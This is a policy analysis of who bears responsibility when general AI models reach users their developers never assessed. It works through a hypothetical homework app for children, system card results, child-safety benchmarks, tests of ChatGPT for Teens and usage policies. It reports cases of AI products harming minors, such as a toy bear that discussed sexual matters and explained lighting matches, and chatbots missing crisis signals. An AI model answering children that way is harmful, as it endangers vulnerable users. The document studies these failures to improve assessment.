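# Who is responsible when a general AI model is deployed to people its developer never assessed?

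## How a general model reaches a product's users, and who does what on the way

A general model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Researchers often call it a "foundation model", which Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* defines as a large-scale base model, trained on vast amounts of data, that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The most relevant here are language models, which take in text and produce text. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models, offer them to the public in their own apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and sell other companies access through an API (application programming interface), which lets those companies' software send text to the model and receive answers.

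The companies that buy this access and build products on it are integrators. Their products include tutoring services, customer support lines, talking toys and chatbots inside messaging apps, such as Snap's My AI. OpenAI and Anthropic call these customers "developers" in their documents. Under the EU's AI Act, an integrator can be a "provider" or a "deployer".

A developer tests its model before release with some idea of who will use it. An integrator may then offer the model to quite different people, and it is often unclear whether anyone has assessed the risk to them. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

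### A hypothetical product: the homework companion

Suppose a small company in the EU sells a homework companion for 11- to 14-year-olds. Pupils type questions about their schoolwork and the companion explains the steps. Parents buy subscriptions for use at home, and some schools buy it for whole classes. The company pays to use a general model through a developer's API and has never trained a model itself. It writes its own instructions for the model and asks for each pupil's year of birth at sign-up.

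### The path of one message

A 12-year-old, halfway through a page of fractions, types that she is stupid and does not want to go to school any more.

Her message goes first to the company's servers. Software there can run it through a filter, which might block it or alert a member of staff. The software then adds the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps the exercise, and a set of standing instructions called the system prompt, which the pupil never sees. The company might use the system prompt to tell the model that its users are aged 11 to 14, that it should keep to schoolwork, and that it should encourage an unhappy child to talk to an adult. The software sends all this text through the API to the developer's servers, or to those of a cloud provider that hosts the model, and the model writes an answer based on it. The company can also filter the answer before the pupil reads it.

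The model also follows rules that its developer has set. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes these layers of instructions as a "prompt stack". The developer's baseline rules rank highest, and neither the integrator nor the user can override them. The integrator's instructions come next, followed by the user's requests and preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a system prompt forbids content about real public figures, so the model should refuse when a user asks for an essay on Taylor Swift. The people who write these layers do not fully see what the others have written, and most developers keep their own system prompts confidential.

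It is unclear how far the homework company can rely on its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims. Some studies report that explicit instructions reduce unsafe answers, while others find that models remain unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions. Telling the model that its users are 11 years old is easy and probably helps, but the company would still have to test how the model then behaves.

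Integrators mostly choose the filters. OpenAI offers a free-standing moderation service, and its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides six written policies that integrators can use with a model that classifies text. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None is about a child in distress, so a company that used only these policies could easily miss the message about not wanting to go to school. OpenAI describes them as a starting point. Integrators can also use other filters. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, built a talking teddy bear named Kumma on an OpenAI model. According to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*, the company told the US consumer group PIRG that it had developed its own moderation system and did not use OpenAI's filters.

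A product can produce a bad result even when each of its components works. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis, another model writes a crisis response, and the employer receives a formal report about what was only ordinary stress. Neumann and Singh argue that such a case would be hard to explain with most current audits, since they examine either the model alone or the finished product from outside.

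### What each party can see and change

| Actor | In the homework example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the general model | Text that arrives through its API, subject to the retention settings | The model, its baseline rules, and the integrator's access |
| Cloud host, if there is one | A company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs the model | Traffic that it checks or stores to detect abuse | Its own filters, and the integrator's access |
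| Integrator | The homework company | Every message, every account, its own instructions and filters | The design, the instructions, the filters, the age limits, the choice of model |
| Adopting organisation | A school | Which pupils use the product, and something of how | Whether to buy it, for which classes, with what supervision |
| User | The pupil, with a parent | The question and the answer | What to type, and a few settings |

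Partnership on AI's own list is longer and includes data suppliers, websites that distribute models, and app stores.

How much the developer can see of its model's use depends heavily on settings the integrator chooses. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have prompts and answers excluded from these logs under Zero Data Retention or a similar arrangement. Automated checks continue, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its staff cannot read the customer's content and receive only a limited signal about the type of activity. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. In return, these customers take on responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

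An integrator that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must first accept one of several arrangements that restrict the ordinary logs. The European homework company might well do this to protect its pupils' privacy, but staff at OpenAI would then be less likely to notice the model treating those pupils badly.

When a cloud host runs a model, the developer may not see any of the prompts or answers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many developers through a service named Bedrock. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic does not receive the content. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, according to AWS's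 *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also does not share customers' prompts and answers with OpenAI and does its own filtering and monitoring.

The homework company has a year of birth for each pupil, though a child can enter a false one, and the school knows the children personally. The developer usually has much less information about users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the hours when the person is active and the age they have stated. That system runs on ChatGPT's consumer plans. For API traffic, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks integrators to attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled string that lets OpenAI link requests from the same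 user but carries no information about age. OpenAI could infer the audience from a system prompt that mentions 11-year-olds, but only if a person or an automated check looks for such details.

Information also travels poorly in the other direction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies along the chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, so it never reaches the organisation that deploys the system. A school that buys the homework companion may not know which model it uses or what tests that model has passed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that large business customers can exert real influence over model developers, but a single school is unlikely to have that influence.

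### When the integrator alters the model or runs it itself

Instead of using the model as the developer supplies it, the homework company could fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples, such as several thousand good explanations of fractions. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the integrator supplies data and knowledge of its field. The result is a model that the developer did not test before release. Microsoft runs an automated safety evaluation on models that customers fine-tune on its service, but logs only whether the model is fit to deploy. The homework company could learn little from a pass about how its new model talks to a discouraged 12-year-old.

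The company could also choose an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own or rented machines. In that case the pupil's message never reaches the developer, who has no logs to inspect and no access to withdraw. Partnership on AI points out that once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer effectively shut down the systems that others build with them. It therefore recommends that developers take the lead on evaluating the model before release, and that companies that adapt it or build applications on it add safety measures suited to their use.

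In exchange, the homework company gains some control. It can examine the model's internals, and nobody can change the model without telling it. But Neumann and Singh warn that even with access to the weights, the services wrapped around an open model can be as opaque as before. Many open models are also altered copies of other altered copies. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that undocumented base models were among the most serious obstacles to tracing a model's origins. The company needs to know which model was the original to look up the tests done on it.

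### Three ways in which a group goes unassessed

A developer's terms sometimes exclude the people a product is meant for. Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*, but lets integrators build products for minors if they add safeguards. A developer with no children among its own customers has less reason to study how its model responds to them. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, but this mainly protects children from other people's requests and doesn't ensure that a model gives a sensible answer to a lonely 11-year-old.

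In other cases, nobody considered the group. A developer may have no rule and no test for a person with dementia who talks to a companion device every evening, or for a farmer who asks a support line about pesticides in a language that the tests barely covered. Developers could learn about such users by asking the integrator before granting access, but most seem not to. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that when PIRG signed up for access to models from several companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked just for basics such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models.

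The third possibility is that the developer has assessed the group, but only in its own consumer product. This is easier to overlook because tests do exist. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, and ChatGPT adds age prediction and parental controls. A 14-year-old who uses the homework companion may be talking to the same model, but with a different system prompt, different filters and whatever parental controls the homework company has built. Results from ChatGPT are some evidence about what will happen to her, but weaker evidence for her 12-year-old brother, because the principles don't cover children under 13 even in ChatGPT.

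### Three meanings of "responsible"

Calling a company responsible can mean that it has a duty to assess a risk before anyone uses the product, that it is able to prevent the harm, or that it is liable and must pay or answer to a court after someone has suffered harm. People who argue about AI products often switch between these meanings without noticing, even though each can apply to a different company.

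Developers' own documents quite openly use what integrators know as a reason to give them duties. OpenAI writes that integrators are "best positioned" to understand the risks of their products, and Anthropic, in its guidelines for organisations that serve minors, calls them "best situated" to know how their users will behave. As claims about knowledge, these are plausible, since the homework company does know more about its pupils than the developer does. The documents then require or encourage the integrator to put safeguards in place. But the integrator has limited means to find out how the model works, and if the model ignores a clear instruction, the integrator can only filter the answers, try other instructions or switch to another model.

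The developer can prevent some harms that the integrator has failed to prevent. In November 2025, PIRG reported that FoloToy's bear Kumma discussed sexual matters and explained how to find and light matches. OpenAI then suspended the toymaker, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Less than two weeks later, the bear was back on sale with a newer OpenAI model, after what FoloToy described as an end-to-end safety audit. OpenAI had the power to stop the product, but the case does not settle whether it also had a duty to assess the bear before PIRG did.

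*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable for the failure. Under this proposal, a record that names the integrator as the system's owner does not by itself make the integrator responsible for layers it cannot control. For the homework companion, the company would be liable for a missing distress filter, and the developer for a model that disregards plain instructions. However, it is difficult to prove which layer failed. If the pupil receives a cruel answer, the cause may be the model, the system prompt, the filter or the way they interact, and her parents, who would have to start the complaint, can see only the question and the answer.

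## What a developer's safety tests show about people they did not include

A homework company that wants to know how a general model treats discouraged 12-year-olds will probably start with the model's system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe its tests and their results. Large parts of these cards cover dangers that depend little on who the user is, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The parts about particular groups of users are short and fairly new.

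### What system cards report about different users

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, devotes about two of its more than 200 pages to child safety. For the longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's aim and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed 84% of the child-safety conversations, give or take 6 points, through the API without a system prompt. It passed 100% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Three other recent Claude models passed 86% to 88% through the API and 96% to 99% on claude.ai.

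But claude.ai is only for adults. An integrator whose users are children writes its own system prompt, and no one can tell from the card whether that prompt will work as well as Anthropic's. The 84% also doesn't predict how a finished product will perform, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra monitoring it uses in production. Still, much the same thing had happened with an earlier model, Fable 5. In that model's card, Anthropic reported worse responses about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said it had largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, which integrators' products do not use.

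It is also unclear how closely the test conversations resemble a child's. Anthropic says that in its longer tests, a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model toward a harmful outcome. That fits an adult who wants help to harm a child, but not a pupil who types that she is stupid, because she isn't trying to steer the model toward anything.

Anthropic sends the model single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, then publishes one pooled figure. Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of these requests through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. Readers cannot tell from these results whether the failures were spread evenly across the languages or were mostly in Hindi. English and French are the only official EU languages tested, so a homework company in Poland has no figure for its Polish-speaking pupils. Anthropic notes that the quality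 of the model's output varies by language.

The card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, so it covers some people in crisis. None of its headings mentions older users or users with disabilities. It includes a benchmark for social bias, but a model's answers to questions about a group are poor evidence of how well the model serves that group's members.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, contains the company's first separate results for users under 18. OpenAI scored how well the models followed its standards for teenagers, with 1 as the best score. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.971 on sexual content, 0.921 on emotional reliance, 0.872 on gore, 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and 0.808 on eating disorders.

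OpenAI built these tests from some of the hardest conversations in its live services and warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often failures happen in ordinary use. The score of 0.808 therefore does not mean that one in five teenagers who mention food gets a bad answer. Because the tests come from the company's own traffic, a group that rarely appears in that traffic, such as people with dementia, will probably be rare in the tests too.

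The tests may also be small. The score on eating disorders rose from the previous model's 0.635, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and their predecessors. If that statement covers eating disorders, the test cannot have included many conversations, because a rise of that size would be significant with about 50 independent conversations per model.

To test how its models handle mental health, OpenAI simulates long conversations with users whose age is not stated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 on mental health, 0.961 on emotional reliance and 0.901 on self-harm, the last down from its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI calls the fall on self-harm statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI scores individual messages, whereas Anthropic scores whole conversations. If a conversation had ten replies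 and each failed independently, a score of 0.901 per message would leave only about 35% of conversations free of failure. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the true share would be higher, but the two companies' percentages are still not directly comparable.

The same card includes results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, and on a version of it for clinicians. These are the closest the card comes to a test for patients, but OpenAI does not break down the results by kind of patient. The table of contents has no section on languages, older people or disability.

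An integrator also has to check which model a score belongs to. OpenAI put the August versions of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT but kept the July versions, under the same names, in its coding agent and its product for office work. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the newer model does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. OpenAI ran those tests with its under-18 protections in place, so the gains were measured in a setting already adjusted for the user's age. An integrator does not start from that setting.

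### How a small group disappears in an average

A product's overall failure rate is the sum, over all groups of users, of each group's share of the conversations times that group's own failure rate:

F = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

Here s is a group's share and r is its failure rate. As an invented example, suppose a model fails in 0.1% of conversations with adults and 2% of those with children.

| Where the model is in use | Children's share | Overall failure rate | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Failures involving children |
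|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests | 1% | 0.12% | 119 | 20 |
| A product for families | 35% | 0.77% | 765 | 700 |
| A product only for children | 100% | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer that measured a failure rate of 0.12% might reasonably be satisfied, but a company that relied on this figure for a children's product would have about 17 times as many failures as it expected.

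When a safety test finds no failures, the failure rate could still be much higher for a group it barely included than for users overall. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below about 0.03%. But if only 100 of those conversations involved children, the limit for children is about 3%, a hundred times higher. A model that failed in 3% of conversations with children and none with adults would have an overall rate of 0.03%, and it would get through 100 conversations with children without a failure about one time in 20.

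The same reasoning applies to perfect scores in system cards. Anthropic's suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A perfect score on a child-safety suite of that size would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2%, or higher if conversations from the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. The rule gives no upper limit on the failure rate for a language or an age group with no test conversations.

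Some test results carry over to people the developer never tested. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb will probably refuse a pensioner as well as a student, since the request is dangerous whoever makes it. Test results are a much weaker guide to how the model will treat untested people when a good answer depends on who is asking, such as someone who is confused, very young or writing in a second language.

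An integrator could in principle do this calculation itself. The homework company knows its own shares, because all its users are pupils, but it doesn't know the failure rates. OpenAI's under-18 scores come from deliberately hard cases and Anthropic's from simulated users with harmful aims, so neither can stand in for r. The failure rate also depends on the system prompt, as the difference between 84% and 100% suggests, so the company would have to measure it on the finished companion. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 realistic conversations with no failures. A small company could generate that many with simulated pupils, but it would then have to show that they behave like real ones.

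### Benchmarks with a child as the user

Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing rates, but their first attempts are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models tested. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 299 requests that a model should refuse when the user is a child. It sent each request to each model under four different system prompts and counted the refusals among the 7,176 answers. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide which answers were refusals, so that model also judged its own answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, even though a child who asks about something frightening often needs more than a refusal.

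*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025) used a finer scale, from 0 to 5, and separated children aged 7 to 12 from adolescents aged 13 to 17. Jiao and Afroogh argued that existing evaluations concentrated on adults, and they found what they call critical safety deficiencies in models including the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini of the time. Their 200 prompts came from collections that researchers had made to attack models in general, so the benchmark is better at showing whether a determined teenager can get round a model's rules than how the model answers an ordinary 8-year-old.

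In the most useful experiment for integrators, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote realistic questions for children aged 7 to 11 in ten categories. They asked them in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with wording that suggested a child, and with the age stated outright. Another language model graded the answers against a rubric drawn from developmental psychology. Wording that suggested a child raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. These gains multiply, so a model at the bottom of both ranges would score about 19% higher with the age stated than with no sign that a child was asking.

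This helps the homework company, because its system prompt can state its pupils' ages. It also means a test with no sign of the user's age will underrate a model in a product that states the age, and overrate it for a child who writes like an adult in a product that doesn't. Stating the age did not solve every problem. Arif and colleagues found that safety varied across languages and countries, and that quality dropped by as much as 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in longer simulated conversations, the kind a pupil has when working through a page of fractions.

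*CAREBench* (2026) covers dangers to children that are easy to miss because the request contains nothing openly forbidden. An answer is acceptable only if the model identifies the risk and refuses, calms the situation or redirects the user appropriately. The failure rate is the share of answers judged unacceptable, and every current frontier model in the evaluation had consequential gaps. *CAREBench* calls for work to make models treat child users appropriately and refuse adults who want help harming a child. "Child safety" in a system card can refer to either aim, so an integrator needs to find out which.

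A grader's judgment of an answer also depends on what they know about the user. OpenAI sets stricter limits for under-18s than for adults on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, so the same answer can count as safe in its general results and unsafe in its results for teenagers. Other facts, such as medical history, matter too. In tests from autumn 2026, a fictional 17-year-old named Vivian asks for support with a restricted diet before a competition. She has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and has fainted after practice. A grader who saw only the diet question might well approve an answer that would be dangerous for her.

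### ChatGPT for Teens and the tests of it

In 2026 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT using invented characters, including one called Vivian. A year earlier, the group and a laboratory at Stanford Medicine had found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people (Common Sense Media, 2025). The versions tested then are now out of date, and the 2026 tests are more relevant because they concern a product that a developer adapted for a particular group.

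OpenAI announced that product on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it is for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI places people in it automatically if they say they are that age or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The product limits sensitive content, reminds users to take breaks and steers students toward a study mode that guides them through a problem. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI also said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

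Common Sense Media ran a full set of teen tests on ChatGPT in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, gives the product the group's worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for everyone under 18. For the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. On accounts for 13-year-olds, ChatGPT offered such a resource in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 63% to 3% for depression prompts.

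Other results were better. ChatGPT told the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the 201 cases, up from 87%. It refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm, and the clinical reviewers considered many of its answers on mental health sound. But it offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD where the experts saw no need for them, which could teach teenagers to ignore them.

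Even within the teenage group, OpenAI's adaptation was coarse. Common Sense Media could not detect any difference between the answers given to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. On matched mental health prompts, the answers became about half as long after the launch but harder to read, rising from roughly a US eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. A test that only checks whether an answer breaks a rule would not detect this change, which matters a good deal to a 13-year-old in trouble.

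The two organisations disagree mostly about the alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The mental health tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

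OpenAI replied that much of this testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company told Common Sense Media that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but it added this requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the draft. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They kept their conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

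The objection is fair and may rule out a large part of the alert test, but the remaining results probably still show that the alerts are unreliable. Suppose only six accounts had been linked for long enough. A system that caught half of such conversations would have less than a 2% chance of missing all six. At the usual 95% level, six misses are compatible with a system that catches up to about 39%, which few parents would call reliable. This argument assumes that the accounts linked for longer were otherwise set up properly. It also doesn't show how well the alerts work on accounts with months of ordinary use, which the testers did not try in the same way.

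OpenAI's point about linking does not affect the crisis answers, since what ChatGPT writes to a teenager about depression should not depend on whether a parent's alerts are active. The weakness in those results is the comparison between the first and second rounds of tests. OpenAI replaced the default models in ChatGPT on August 6, in the middle of the first round, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the second. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change of model could explain differences between the rounds. It did not calculate how far its raters agreed. The fall in hotline referrals may therefore have little to do with the teen settings. The 74% figure is more reliable as a description of what the test accounts received after the launch.

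Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, and Tech Policy Press lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of the group's testing institute. Its verdict in this case still went against OpenAI. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, told Futurism that the new version was not "acting that differently" from the old one and that parents would have no way to notice (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

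### Whether the protections reach products built through the API

Most of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not extend to an integrator's product, such as a homework companion. According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT for Teens consists of prompts, filters, settings and interface changes that ChatGPT applies when an account's owner is, or seems to be, a teenager. It is not a separate model that an integrator could choose. The parental alerts, quiet hours, break reminders and study hours all require a ChatGPT account, but a pupil can use the homework companion without one. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the API.

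OpenAI built under-18 safety into the later stages of GPT-6 Astra's training, so that the model applies stricter limits when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". An integrator that uses Astra presumably benefits from this training if the model receives the user's age. OpenAI handles this itself in ChatGPT. It wrote in 2025 that it applied its content protections for teenagers to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up, and through parental controls. When a pupil enters her year of birth in the homework companion, only the homework company receives it, and the company must pass it on in its system prompt. OpenAI's published scores come from tests with its under-18 protections in place, so they are weak evidence about a product whose protection of minors depends entirely on one sentence from the integrator.

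One of Common Sense Media's experiments shows that a model's answers can reflect a child's age while the product's protections for minors stay off. Testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, locker combinations and puberty. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved the accounts into the teen version. A parent who read those answers might easily have believed that the protections were on. An integrator could make the same mistake after a few trial conversations in which the model gives a child kind, simple answers.

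The homework company would therefore have to build its own age check and its own filter for signs of distress, and arrange for a parent or someone else to receive the filter's alerts. Researchers have begun to make some of these parts. Arif and colleagues, for example, trained one model to judge whether an answer is safe for a child and another to write safe ones. Both are aimed at ages 7 to 11, so they would suit the companion's youngest pupils better than its 14-year-olds. The company would also need to test them on its own pupils' questions, in the language those pupils use.

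## Usage policies on minors and other vulnerable users, and how they are enforced

Whether the homework company has to build an age check or a distress filter depends first on its contract with the developer. The contract includes a usage policy that lists the uses the developer forbids and the safeguards it expects integrators to add. A company that breaks the policy can lose access to the model, and its product may then suddenly stop working.

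### What the developers allow

OpenAI and Anthropic let integrators build products for 11- to 14-year-olds. Google forbids it, at least in the terms of its ordinary developer service.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, integrators may not expose minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, shame their bodies, or promote dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods to them. OpenAI also bans underage sexual or violent roleplay and all sexual exploitation of minors. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, API customers may not let minors use OpenAI's services without a parent's or guardian's consent. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, also barred customers from sending it personal information about children under 13 or under the local age of digital consent, which would have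 made a product for 11-year-olds hard to run. The restrictions in the 2025 agreement omit that rule.

A company can follow all of these rules without assessing anything. Neither the usage policies nor the services agreement requires the homework company to test the companion on children's questions, write down the risks or tell OpenAI how old its pupils are. The agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the model's answers suit its use, but doesn't require it to show OpenAI the result.

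Anthropic goes further and requires companies whose products serve minors to follow separate guidelines under its *Usage Policy*. In these guidelines, Anthropic suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring, and educational material that teaches minors to use the product safely. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and should state publicly that they comply with child safety and privacy law. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, which it warns is not infallible, and promises periodic audits.

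It is less clear how binding the safeguards are. The usage policy requires organisations to follow the guidelines, but in the guidelines Anthropic writes that organisations "should" add safeguards, which "may include" the four examples, and later calls them recommendations. If an organisation has a high violation rate and has not adopted them, Anthropic may ask it to do so, and may suspend it if it refuses. A homework company with few recorded violations could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will not ask it to adopt them.

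Google has the strictest policy. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids integrators to use the API in any product that is directed at people under 18 or "likely to be accessed by" them. The second condition covers far more than toys and tutoring, since teenagers also use recipe apps and bus companies' support chats. Read literally, it bars the API from much of the public web, and many integrators are probably in breach without having thought of themselves as serving children. A ban like this can also affect the developer's own duties under the EU AI Act.

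The ban may not cover every route to Google's models. Google states that these terms do not govern direct use of its cloud platform, which sells the same family of models through a service called Vertex AI. In *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API*, a post on Google's cloud forum, the user masachika asked whether the age limit applied there too and was told that it applies however a company reaches the API. A forum reply carries less weight than a contract, but a small company trying to follow the rules could easily be unsure what they are.

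xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* is for API users aged at least 18. That describes the customer who signs up and does not settle whether children may talk to the customer's toy. SpaceXSI has separate terms for consumers, for which ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, gives a minimum age of 13 or the local minimum. For Meta's products, ConductAtlas also quotes a minimum of 13, with a parent's permission required under 18. These are second-hand quotations, so they are less certain than the terms the other developers publish themselves.

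| Developer | Minimum age in its own chatbot | Integrators' products for minors | Medical advice from integrators' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed with parental consent | Tailored advice only with a licensed professional involved |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with added safeguards | Only after review by a qualified person, and with disclosure that AI was used |
| Google | 13, according to ConductAtlas | Forbidden through the Gemini API | Forbidden through the Gemini API |

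### Patients, people in crisis and everyone else

The rules on health protect patients mainly by requiring a professional to be involved. OpenAI forbids tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Its *Service terms* (2026) also state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any diagnosis, mental health assessment, change of dose or interpretation of symptoms before it reaches someone who might rely on it.

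Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works, and wellness content about sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise from review by a qualified person. The exemption makes sense for a leaflet but is harder to apply to a conversation. A woman who asks a wellness app for tips on stress may write ten minutes later that she has stopped eating and feels faint. If the model starts to interpret her symptoms, the exemption no longer applies and a qualified person should review the answer before she sees it, but nobody qualified is reading the chat.

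OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Neither usage policy specifies what a product must do when a user in crisis writes to it, such as naming a hotline or alerting a member of staff. If the homework companion answers the pupil who calls herself stupid with a cheerful hint about fractions, the company behind it has broken no rule in either policy. OpenAI also bans inferring people's emotions in educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons. A distress filter that infers emotions is therefore probably allowed, but a dashboard that shows teachers each pupil's mood probably isn't.

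These policies mention older people and people with disabilities mostly as possible victims of exploitation. Anthropic forbids deceptive or abusive practices, such as predatory lending, that exploit people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. OpenAI forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A well-meaning company that sells a talking companion to people with dementia breaks neither rule, and neither developer gives it a list of safeguards like the one Anthropic has for minors. None of the three developers has a rule about offering a product in a language the developer barely tested.

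### How the same model can be closed to children and sold for their use

An age limit in a chatbot's terms restricts who may open an account with the developer, but it does not restrict the model. When a developer runs its own chatbot, it is also the product maker, so it holds the accounts, sets the filters and has to deal with parents. When it sells API access, it contracts with a company, which makes its own agreement with the children or their parents.

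According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, Anthropic announced that it would flag Claude users it suspects of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. It later said that it would ask some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* explains that the privacy policy behind these checks covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, while users of the developer platform come under separate terms. A 12-year-old who loses her Claude account could therefore still talk to the same model through a homework companion built on the developer platform.

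Global Village Space's *Anthropic Updates Policy to Allow Minors to Use AI Systems* describes Anthropic's 2024 decision to start letting teenagers and younger children use other companies' apps built on its models, provided those companies added safety features. Anthropic is more cautious when it deals with schools directly. Its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* allow a school to give access to its employees but make no such provision for pupils.

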